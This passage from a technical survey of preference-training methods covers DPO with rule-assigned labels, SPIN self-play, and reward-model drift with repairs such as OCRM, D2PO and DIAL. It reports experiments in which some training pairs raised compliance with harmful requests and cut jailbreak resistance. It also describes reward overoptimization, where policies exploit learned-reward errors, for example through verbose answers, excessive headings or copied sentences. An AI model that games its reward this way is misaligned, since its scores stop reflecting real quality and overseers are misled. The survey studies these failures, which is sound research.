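The three kinds of rule-labeled pairs gave the worst results for every policy. With 100 prompts, Llama's rise from 27% to 64% is more than five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Smaller differences, such as the one between 29% and 40% for Qwen, are less certain. The table doesn't include results for the policies before DPO, so it doesn't show how much any run improved or reduced safety.

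All these figures depend on GPT-4o's scores. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. By that measure, replacing SafeRLHF's rejected answers with the policy's own still looks harmful, raising average compliance from 74% to 86%. But training on the policy's own samples no longer looks safest, because its compliance rate is 54%, compared with 36% for the pool of eleven models. The phrase count is probably less reliable, because a policy can refuse in unusual words. For one Mistral policy, it gave 90% compliance, compared with 4% by GPT-4o's scores.

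General skills seemed unaffected. In separate runs with UltraFeedback prompts, Llama's average on five benchmarks stayed between 56% and 58% whichever pairs it was trained on, and Qwen's stayed at 63%. These benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, so they may miss changes in what a policy writes. Some individual scores also changed more than the averages. After training on pairs that ranked GPT-4o's answers above its own, a Mistral policy scored 37% on a test of general knowledge and 50% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 47% and 39% after training on the original pairs.

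### Looking for the shortcut

Wang and colleagues think the policies learned to recognise the author of an answer instead of learning what makes it safe. To test how easy that would be, they trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. When GPT-4o had written the chosen answers and the policy the rejected ones, the classifier separated them almost perfectly. The two groups overlapped much more when the policy had written both. DPO's loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but fell slowly on the policy's own.

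This is consistent with a source confound but doesn't prove one. A linear classifier could also separate the answers perfectly if every chosen answer refused a harmful request and every rejected answer complied, and it would then be using the difference that training is supposed to teach. Across the runs, compliance was lowest when the answers were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very easy pairs offer a shortcut and very hard ones contain too little information about safety, but the runs also differed in their texts and in what determined the labels.

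They then tried to remove three possible shortcuts from the pairs that ranked SafeRLHF's chosen answer above the policy's own. Compliance was 51% before these changes. The policy's samples were longer than the dataset's answers, so they matched the average lengths, and compliance was 49%. When they removed formatting debris, such as list symbols and stray speaker names, compliance was 60%. Finally, they kept only pairs in which GPT-4 had rated both answers equally relevant to the prompt, and compliance was 53%. With 100 prompts, none of these differences in compliance is clearly distinguishable from chance.

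Therefore, neither length, formatting nor relevance seems to explain the harm on its own. But two authors can differ in hundreds of other ways, and a network can combine many slight differences to tell them apart. Matching the average length also leaves length differences within individual pairs.

### A larger model over its smaller sibling

Geng and colleagues started from the supervised version of Tülu 3 and trained it with DPO on about 265,000 pairs. The table shows the resulting model's average on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The last column shows its average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Higher is better in both columns.

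| Training pairs | What set the label | General benchmarks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | Rule | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Rule | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | Rule | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers | GPT-4o | 62.9 | – |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | GPT-4o | 63.0 | 79.1 |

Training on the best rule-labeled dataset gave slightly higher scores on general benchmarks than training on the original Tülu 3 pairs. However, GPT-4o rated the rule-labeled set's chosen answers lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's. About a third of the policy's gain from this training came from AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, but it also gained 11.4 points on competition mathematics and 7.4 on school mathematics.

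The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues kept the same texts but used GPT-4o's labels, the average score was half a point lower. The earlier calculation for random errors suggested that GPT-4o's labels might help, because reversing one label in five should weaken a close preference by about 40%. GPT-4o's labels raised the truthfulness score from 57.7 to 62.4, but they lowered the competition mathematics score from 42.6 to 40.6 and did worse on AlpacaEval. Geng and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval result to GPT-4o's bias toward long answers, since the policy trained on its labels wrote about 200 more characters per answer and AlpacaEval corrects for length.

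A label that agrees with GPT-4o's can still be wrong. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* instead checked size-based labels against known correct answers. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the rule picked that answer 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on tasks that required searching for information, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. These pairs made up less than a quarter of the total. In most of the others, both answers were wrong, so the check couldn't show which was better.

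*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the difference in ability between two models from the difference in quality between two particular answers. The size rule depends on the difference in ability, on the assumption that a difference in quality usually follows.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the direction of the labels mattered. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2. Training the model only to imitate its own answers gave 62.7, so the gain depended on the contrast with worse text. The effects are small but in the predicted directions.

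### How a gap between weak answers can help

Another experiment shows more clearly what a policy learns from such pairs. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the labels, it averaged 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it averaged 6.1. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4.

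DPO had trained the policy to keep adding headings rather than to aim for three. Geng and colleagues say this shows that a policy can go beyond its training data in whatever way the chosen outputs differ from the rejected ones. That helps if the difference is accuracy, but with headings it made the result unreadable. Similarly, the linear reward learned from short answers favoured a 400-word answer that labelers would have disliked.

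They also prove that a gap can be enough for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. The student trains to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher, and it may already be better than both. Each step moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so whatever the teachers have in common cancels out. What remains points partly towards the truth, because the better teacher is closer to it, and partly elsewhere, because the two teachers make different mistakes. With a small enough learning rate and a suitable stopping point, the student improves if

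(teachers' gap in skill) × (student's room to improve) > (student's skill) × (overlap)

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' mistakes aligns with the student's own mistakes. If the problem has many dimensions and the teachers' mistakes are random, the overlap is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that in more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy would work for a student with 80% accuracy.

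Real models learn from similar text and pick up similar habits, so their mistakes aren't random. If the student is already too wordy and the better teacher is wordier than the worse one, training makes the student even wordier, which can outweigh what it learns about accuracy. A harmful source confound has the same effect, because the two authors differ in some way that makes the policy worse.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, always marking the larger model's answer as better. Scores improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one left the policy below its starting score. Both answers became less probable during training, which Geng and colleagues suspect is especially harmful when both are much better than anything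 the policy would write. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that preferring the 7-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one in ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to search for information, didn't improve a stronger policy.

Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen answers added little once those answers came from a model about as good as the policy. This seems to contradict *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found that the quality of the chosen answer affected results most. The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found its large effects on AlpacaEval, while its school mathematics scores hardly changed. AlpacaEval is only one of the 11 benchmarks Geng and colleagues used.

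### Repeating the rule: SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied the rule "the reference beats the policy's sample" over several rounds. Their method, SPIN, starts from a policy already trained to imitate a set of reference answers. The policy writes a new answer to each prompt, then trains with DPO's loss on pairs in which the reference is the chosen output and the new answer is the rejected one. In the next round, the updated policy writes the rejected answers and is also the starting model.

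Chen and colleagues took the references they call human-annotated from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Their experiment therefore compared a 7-billion-parameter policy with a stronger model rather than with people.

With 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised the supervised version of Zephyr over four rounds from 58.14 to 63.16 on six benchmarks. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added less. One round did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on roughly 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The scores are low by current standards, but SPIN was early evidence that a policy could improve by training on preference pairs without a judge.

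In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the policy was asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. It first gave exact percentages, which it had probably made up. The reference answer began with a disclaimer about not having current data, and after one round of SPIN, the policy's answer began with a similar disclaimer about the latest statistics. The disclaimer is an improvement, though it is also a habit picked up from the reference's author.

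Suppose the references admit a lack of data in 30% of answers and the policy does so in 5%. Under the log-ratio formula for assigned labels, such an admission raises the reward by 2.10 points. The increase falls to 0.10 once the policy does it in 28% of answers, and to zero at 30%. The reward for every other difference shrinks in the same way as the policy approaches the references, so the references limit how good the policy can become. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches a stable optimum only when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the references, and they acknowledge that this limits the policy's performance.

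Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that training becomes unstable near that point. If the policy produces exactly the reference answer, the two implicit rewards are equal and the loss is 0.69 whatever the policy does next, so the loss doesn't constrain the policy. If the texts are only similar, and both sources produce them equally often, then with unlimited data the loss is lowest when the policy stays unchanged. But the labels are then random, and with only 50,000 pairs a policy can still lower its loss by memorising which text happened to be the reference.

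In one test of SPIN, the policy's average on ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 41.14 in the third round, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth. *SPACE* (2025) also found that SPIN and two variants got worse after their peaks. The instability was evident earlier. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that SPIN's official code draws the rejected answers from the two previous policies, although the published algorithm specifies only the latest. Their tests with a 2-billion-parameter model confirmed that the mixture was needed.

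*Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes a fix, T-SPIN, that adds another assigned label. It marks the current policy's answer as better than the original policy's answer to the same prompt, so there is still a difference to learn from when the references no longer provide one. T-SPIN also removes the starting model from the reward. The average score rose to 43.47 by the fifth round with the extra comparison, and to 41.79 without it. More than half the gain over the original policy came from one instruction-following test, where the score rose from 2.76 to 31.08. The new label is based on the assumption that training has improved the policy, so T-SPIN also rewards any answers that training has made worse.

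Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* that SPIN could make the reference answers less probable even while it widened the gap between references and samples. Their method, TPAW, gives a reference answer six times the weight whenever the current policy makes it less probable than an earlier policy did. It also draws rejected answers from the last three policies. In the fourth round, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.77 with TPAW and 64.88 with SPIN on the six benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had used, up from 63.93 before either. SPIN levelled off in this experiment but didn't decline.

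These changes make training steadier, but they still treat the reference as the better answer without any check that it is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the references limits what TPAW can achieve.

### Missing judgement or source confound?

Geng and colleagues' size-based pairs and SPIN's pairs had no judge, yet both improved general skills, so the lack of a judge can't by itself explain the harm in Wang and colleagues' safety runs. A source confound isn't always harmful either, since it was complete in the size-based pairs, where the larger model wrote every chosen answer and the smaller one wrote every rejected answer. The result seems to depend on how else the two models differ. Sibling models probably differ mainly in ability, while GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter policy also differ in vocabulary, tone and how they refuse.

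Geng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Relabeling fixed texts with GPT-4o reversed about a fifth of the labels and changed the average by 0.5 points. Keeping the size rule but changing which models wrote the texts moved the average from below 57.2 to above 63. The relabeling test is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because GPT-4o still preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, so most of the source confound remained. The test shows that a judge added little to these pairs, but not what would happen if authorship no longer predicted the label.

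The safety runs have a different problem. Replacing a rejected answer with the policy's own changed the text, removed the human judgement and made authorship predict the label, all at once. *DCRM* (2025) classifies preference datasets by whether the answers come from one source or two and, separately, by whether a reward model or a fixed rule sets the label. Wang and colleagues' pools of six and eleven models mix sources but use a reward model. Average compliance was 28% and 22% with these pools, against 54% to 57% with a rule, so mixing authors evidently isn't enough to cause the worst results. But a reward model both judges the answers and lets one author's text appear on either side, so the lower compliance could be due to the judgement or to the weaker link between author and label.

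Wang and colleagues describe a variant that would have helped separate the two, in which a reward model ranks GPT-4o's answers together with the policy's own. Their full table of safety results does not include it.

Wrong labels remain a plausible cause when the chosen answer comes from SafeRLHF. The policies had already had safety training, so many of their samples were presumably refusals, and the rule marked these as worse too. Suppose 70% of a policy's samples are safe. If 80% of the dataset's chosen answers are safe, the log-ratio formula gives safety a reward of 0.54 points. If only 60% are, it gives safety a penalty of 0.44. Wang and colleagues don't report the percentage of safe answers for either the policies' samples or the dataset's chosen answers.

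This explanation fits GPT-4o's answers less well. GPT-4o refuses most openly harmful requests, so its answers should usually have been at least as safe as the policy's, but average compliance was still 54%. A source confound seems more likely. Training could lower the DPO loss by making the policy's own style of answer less probable, including its refusals, without making GPT-4o's answers much more probable. The near-zero loss is consistent with that, although nobody measured which outputs became more probable instead.

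The *Index SLM Technical Report* compared human-written refusals with the model's own, and its results also suggest that authorship matters. The human-written refusals made the model refuse too much. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite effect, but in both cases the chosen text came from a writer other than the model being trained.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) provides more direct evidence from pairs like Geng and colleagues'. Style alone easily separated the two models' answers, and the paper links this to unstable DPO training and worse results, though the link is only a correlation. Length distinguished the models in the Qwen and Gemma pairs but not in those from Olmo 2. Another distinguishing feature was a marker that prompts can ask the model to put before its final answer. The paper treats the marker as a sign of which model wrote the text, but a model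 that includes it when asked is also following instructions better.

The evidence favours the source confound over the missing judgement as the main cause of harm, but less firmly than the two headline results suggest, partly because those results measure different things. In Geng and colleagues' safety tests, the pairs that gave the best general score cut jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, while refusals of plain unsafe requests stayed at about 96%. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, scoring 57.6 against 71.1, so the size rule favoured outputs from the less resistant model. The log-ratio formula predicts a decline in that case.

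That explanation doesn't account for the whole pattern. Resistance also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, whose larger model is harder to jailbreak, and to 79.1 with Tülu 3's pairs, which GPT-4o had scored. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which all these datasets share. If they are right, neither using a judge nor choosing better models to write the responses would have fully prevented the decline.

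The experiments also differ in whose text they rejected. Wang and colleagues' rule always rejected the policy's own samples, while both answers in each pair of Geng and colleagues' main experiment came from other models. Geng and colleagues' reversed-label run rejected the policy's own answers, and its average score fell by 0.7 points, but the chosen answers came from a weaker model. SPIN rejects the policy's own answers in every pair and still improved results on general benchmarks. Chen and colleagues didn't test SPIN on harmful requests, and Geng and colleagues didn't train on safety prompts alone, so it is unclear whether the harm in *More is Less* comes from rejecting the policy's own text, from the subject of the prompts, or from both.

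## How learned rewards fare on new outputs, and what repairs them

Training changes the policy, and its outputs soon differ from the texts in the labeled training pairs, whether a person, a judge model or a rule supplied the labels. The learned reward then has to score unlabeled text. If those scores are inaccurate, the policy can earn more reward without getting better at the task.

### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

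Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's average score for the policy's outputs keeps rising while their quality, as rated by people or a gold reward model, levels off or falls.

Selection is part of the cause. A learned score is true quality plus some error, and training favours high scores whether they come from quality or error. If quality and error vary independently across outputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, an output that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better on average. Errors also tend to be larger on unfamiliar text. If their standard deviation there is 2 points, the same high-scoring output is only 0.6 points better. Quality falls outright when the policy learns to produce something that gets a high learned reward but that labelers dislike, as happened with the linear reward and 400-word answers.

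Ackermann and colleagues built a small example that shows the whole process. The policy's outputs are points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface above it, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. They fitted the reward model to comparisons between points from the starting policy. It ranked those points well, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward of the policy's outputs rose at first and then fell.

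### Accuracy on the policy's later outputs

Measuring the same thing for text requires a true reward that can be computed at any time. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) used four artificial tasks with such a reward in *D2PO*. In one, the policy earns a point for each of 30 common words it includes in a 50-word output. In another, it works through arithmetic expressions, and the reward depends on how closely its steps match the correct ones. The researchers trained a reward model on 50,000 preference pairs collected in advance, froze it, and trained a policy on its labels. At intervals they sampled new pairs from the policy and checked how often the reward model picked the better output.

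Accuracy fell on most of the tasks, at some points to about 50%, which made the reward model's labels no better than chance. Harder comparisons might explain some of the decline, since two samples from a well-trained policy can be nearly equal in quality. But a second reward model, which received new labels during training, stayed well above chance, so harder comparisons can't explain all of it. The policies for these tasks had at most 1.3 billion parameters. In a more realistic chat experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, updating the reward model gave a smaller advantage in accuracy.

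A DPO-trained policy supplies its own implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model…* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares that reward with a separately trained, explicit reward model. Both kinds were trained on comparisons from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward was about 3% less accurate on average and 7% less at worst.

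Those datasets differ in their prompts and labelers as well as their outputs, so Lin and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the outputs. They kept UltraFeedback's held-out prompts, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, and asked GPT-4 to judge the new pairs. This test suits an answer like C in the opening example, because the judge reads the new text instead of reusing an old label. The explicit reward model again did better, on answers from both the ordinary instruction-tuned model and a version trained with several rounds of DPO.

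The difference also affected what a policy learned. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which brought its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 10.1%. They then sampled new answers over two further rounds. Labeling these answers with the explicit reward model raised the win rate to 13.9%, while labeling them with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%.

This fits the earlier suggestion that judging is easier to learn than writing, since an implicit reward depends on how well the policy can write an output. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a second model with DPO and used it only as a judge, it did about as well overall as an ordinary reward model. Problems arose mostly when the policy judged its own outputs, which prevented training from converging on two of the four tasks. They suspect that training the policy on machine-made labels had contaminated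 its judgement. If so, keeping the judge separate may matter more than the formula for its reward.

These tests covered 2024 models, but newer reward models also lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on three helpfulness datasets and tested each model on all three. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on the datasets' own labels.

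| Training data | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic helpfulness test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The HelpSteer3 model is 18.4 points less accurate on Anthropic's comparisons than on its own test set, but that figure overstates the accuracy lost by training on the wrong dataset. Even the model trained on Anthropic's data reaches only 72.6% there, perhaps because those labels are noisier. The HelpSteer3 model scores 11.7 points below that model on the same comparisons, which is a better measure of the loss. Across all their experiments, which included safety datasets and a second family of models, Le and colleagues found an average loss of 5.2 points.

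Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model trained on real labels supplies the labels for a larger one. On unfamiliar datasets, these machine-made labels lowered performance by only another 1.2 points on average with the simplest method, so changing the data did more harm than replacing the labeler. But they warn that prompts, responses and labeling rules all change together between these datasets. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and the datasets also differ in size. Attributing a drop to the outputs alone requires a test like the one with Llama-3-8B's new answers.

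### Fresh labels on current outputs

The direct repair is to have labelers judge the policy's current outputs. After an initial batch of labels, Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect three-quarters of the rest during the first half of training. Each time they retrained the reward model, they started from the original language model and used every label collected so far.

Ziegler and colleagues compared this with spending the same 60,000 labels entirely on the original model's outputs. People preferred the summaries from the policy with fresh labels 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its table of results gives 64%.) On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way, fresh labels made no real difference. They thought this might be because 5,000 labels were enough for either task.

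The summarization results are noisy, since repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels lost 60% of its comparisons with one trained on half as many. The policy also mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit and 98% for news. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate, and the labelers apparently used it as a quick sign of accuracy. On Reddit, they preferred the copied summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time. The researchers had wanted something closer to real summarizing, but fast collection made quality control difficult, and they failed to catch the problem. Because the reward model was trained on fresh labels, it learned the labelers' shortcuts along with the rest of their judgment of the new outputs.

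Collecting labels continuously also meant that one software bug could stop labeling, reward modeling and policy training together. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead: label a set of the policy's outputs, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then sample and label again. Anthropic's roughly weekly updates for HH-RLHF were close to this plan.

Some later methods repeat only part of the cycle. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), by Dong and colleagues, each round samples new outputs from the policy, but a reward model trained beforehand labels them, as Ackermann and colleagues explain. The labeler therefore adds no new judgements.

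The obvious reason to leave out human labelers is cost. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human preference, 60,000 labels would cost at least $60,000 today. An AI judge is far cheaper. Singhal and colleagues paid $60 for GPT-4 to label 500 pairs during a training run, or 12 cents a pair.

### Giving old comparisons new weights

Off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), proposed by Ackermann and colleagues, retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with importance weights, using no new labels or samples.

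The weight comes from asking how often each pair would appear if the current policy had written the dataset. Suppose the starting model wrote both outputs, y and y′, and a labeler preferred y. The probability of that record is

P(x) × starting model(y) × starting model(y′) × P(labeler prefers y)

If the policy had written the outputs instead, the probability would be

P(x) × policy(y) × policy(y′) × P(labeler prefers y)

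Here x is the prompt, and both models' probabilities are for that prompt. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the importance weight:

w = [policy(y) × policy(y′)] / [starting model(y) × starting model(y′)]

The prompt's probability cancels, and so does the labeler's preference if the labeler responds only to the texts, not to who wrote them. If the policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write y and half as likely to write y′, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight gives, on average, the reward model's loss on pairs from the current policy. With unlimited data, the retrained model is the best approximation for the current policy's outputs rather than the starting model's.

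This formula assumes that the label records a real comparison. With assigned labels, a sufficiently flexible reward model learns the log ratio between the two sources where it has enough examples, and reweighting the pairs doesn't change that target. The formula also requires the probability that the original writer gave each text, a limitation that Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. This would matter for a dataset like UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 models.

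Long outputs can also make the weights extremely large. If a policy makes every token 5% more likely than the starting model did, a pair of 100-token outputs gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few pairs can then determine the whole fit. OCRM's theoretical error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a weight of 17,000 makes the bound nearly useless at any realistic dataset size.

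The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1, which adds some bias but improves stability. OCRM's language-model experiments use a power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into e⁰·¹, or about 1.1. The main experiments also replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% the starting model's probability and 10% the policy's. By that formula, the ratio can't exceed 10 before flattening, so no pair's final weight can exceed 1.0023. Weights can fall further below 1, to about 0.9 for a ratio of e⁻¹⁰⁰. The comparisons therefore count almost equally when the reward model is retrained.

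Even so, OCRM produced large gains. Ackermann and colleagues used a gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs from each starting model and to judge the final policies. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference responses, in percent. Most of the runs use the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), but the 6.9-billion-parameter runs use GRPO. WPO and RLP are competing repairs, discussed below. OCRM retrained its reward model twice, after 100,000 and 200,000 samples.

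| Starting model and task | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | RLP | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, summaries | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | – | 75.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | – | 79.8 |
| Pythia-1B, chat | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |

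The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. OCRM was ahead in every comparison, though only by a few points on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and final judge, OCRM still raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward-model training lengthened a run by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes on eight GPUs.

Besides changing the weights, OCRM moves the reference point of the KL penalty each time it retrains the reward model, so that the penalty limits drift from the latest policy instead of from the starting model. It also resets part of the PPO algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes in single runs with Pythia-1B on summaries. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and PPO with the reset won 60.0%. Moving the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the figure to 67.5%, and the full method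 reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from moving the penalty, which doesn't correct the reward. Weakening the original penalty also helped PPO, but not enough to match OCRM.

The remaining 4.2 points may not come from the weights either, because no run retrained the reward model with equal weights. Such a run would also have produced a slightly different reward model, and some of the errors that a policy had learned to exploit in the first model might no longer have earned it extra reward. The difference is also small for a single run, since win rates across OCRM's repeated runs had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points.

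A test of different powers comes closest to the missing comparison. Using the version that retrains once, Ackermann and colleagues got win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% with powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, and 64.4% with ordinary PPO. These runs did not cap the ratios, and a power of 0.03 turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into a weight of about 20. The last run could therefore weight pairs very unequally, yet it did no better than the first, whose weights were nearly equal. This suggests that the weighting contributed little. The idea behind it may still be sound, because OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three stages in the example with points on a plane, where the weights needed no flattening.

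Weighted preference optimization (WPO) applies a similar idea to DPO. Zhou and colleagues (2024) multiply each pair's DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities for the two outputs, without dividing by the original writer's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is a proper correction only if the original writer was equally likely to write every output.

Suppose the policy writes each of two answers 1% of the time, while the starting model wrote the first 10% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. In 10,000 samples from the starting model, the first answer appears about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times. Importance weights of 0.1 and 10 give each answer a total weight of about 100, which matches their equal frequency under the policy. WPO gives each of these samples a weight of 0.01, so the first answer still counts about 100 times as much as the second.

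WPO's advantage is that it works when nobody knows where the outputs came from. In the table above, it beats DPO in three rows and trails it in the other three, including both chat tasks, although Ackermann and colleagues describe it as a consistent improvement on DPO.

### Machine labels on new samples

Reward learning on policy, or RLP, replaces the missing judgement with agreement among the policy's own outputs. Lang and colleagues (2024) proposed two versions. In the one Ackermann and colleagues tested, the policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a small language model groups answers that imply one another. If the largest group has enough members, RLP marks one of its answers as chosen and an answer from another group as rejected. RLP then trains the reward model on these pairs.

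The label favors the most common answer. This rule is plausible for factual questions, where right answers agree and wrong ones tend to differ from one another, but much less plausible for summaries or advice, where the most common answer may just be the blandest. It also does little against overoptimization. If the policy has learned to end every answer with an empty phrase that the reward model scores highly, the phrase appears in every group, and the new labels give no reason to penalize it. If most answers contain a rewarded falsehood, they may form the largest group, in which case RLP will reward the falsehood again.

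RLP did worse than PPO in three of the four settings where Ackermann and colleagues compared them. In the Pythia-1B summary runs, its win rate had a standard deviation of 9.7 points, far larger than any other method's. The researchers found no public code for RLP and wrote their own version, which required at least four matching answers per group instead of the original five, so the original might do better.

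D2PO, a method from Singhal and colleagues, supplements a small number of labels from a trusted judge with labels from a reward model. The policy samples pairs of outputs, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO. At intervals, the judge (a program, GPT-4 or a gold reward model in the experiments) labels a few of the recent pairs, and both the reward model and the policy train on those labels. The reward model never trains on its own labels, which keeps its errors from feeding back into it.

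In the artificial tasks, the judge labeled 1,000 to 4,000 pairs during training, and the reward model labeled 16 to 32 times as many. On one task, D2PO needed about 100 new judgements to reach a reward that took 300 when training only on the judge's labels. It also reached a higher final reward on two of the tasks, but its advantage on arithmetic was unclear. Choosing the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate generally worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

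Given 500 new judgements from GPT-4, D2PO improved a 7-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback more than the alternatives did. However, the policies did not improve consistently on AlpacaEval. Singhal and colleagues point out that their judges' preferences may not match those used in AlpacaEval.

D2PO assumes that a reward model trained on recent labels can judge other outputs from roughly the same policy. This is more plausible than assuming that a reward model trained only on the starting model's outputs can judge them, because the recently labeled samples and the unlabeled ones probably have similar strengths and faults. The assumption will fail for a fault that first appears between updates, or one so rare that none of the labeled pairs contains it.

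### Adapting the reward model without labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains the reward model on new outputs as well as old ones, but without labels for which new outputs are better. The method, DIAL, adds a second network, called a critic, that learns to distinguish old outputs from new ones using the reward model's embeddings (the lists of numbers in which it represents each text). The reward model is trained both to rank the old pairs correctly and to make its embeddings of old and new outputs indistinguishable to the critic. The hope is that any feature of the embeddings that separates good old outputs from bad ones will then do the same for new outputs.

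A theorem in the paper bounds the reward model's error on new outputs:

error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K / 2) × distance

K limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to another. The theorem measures the distance between texts with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the old texts would have to move to become the new ones. But DIAL reduces the distance between embeddings, which it can do by giving a good text and a bad text the same embedding.

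Wu and Choudhury give an example of this failure. Suppose the old task is to find the vegetable in a list of fruit, and the new task is to find the fruit in a list of vegetables. The reward model could match new vegetables with old fruit and succeed, or it could match fruit with fruit, learn to reward "not fruit", and get every new answer wrong. In their tests with five kinds of food, DIAL chose the right item 56% of the time on average, compared with 32% for a model trained only on the old pairs and the 20% expected from guessing.

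Aligning the old and new outputs gets harder as training improves the policy. Suppose half the old outputs are good and 90% of the new ones are. If the embeddings record only quality and DIAL matches the two collections exactly, half the new outputs must share embeddings with bad old ones. Only 10% of the new outputs are bad, so the reward model treats at least 40% of the new outputs as bad when they are good. DIAL works best when the proportion of good outputs stays about the same, but developers want the policy to raise it.

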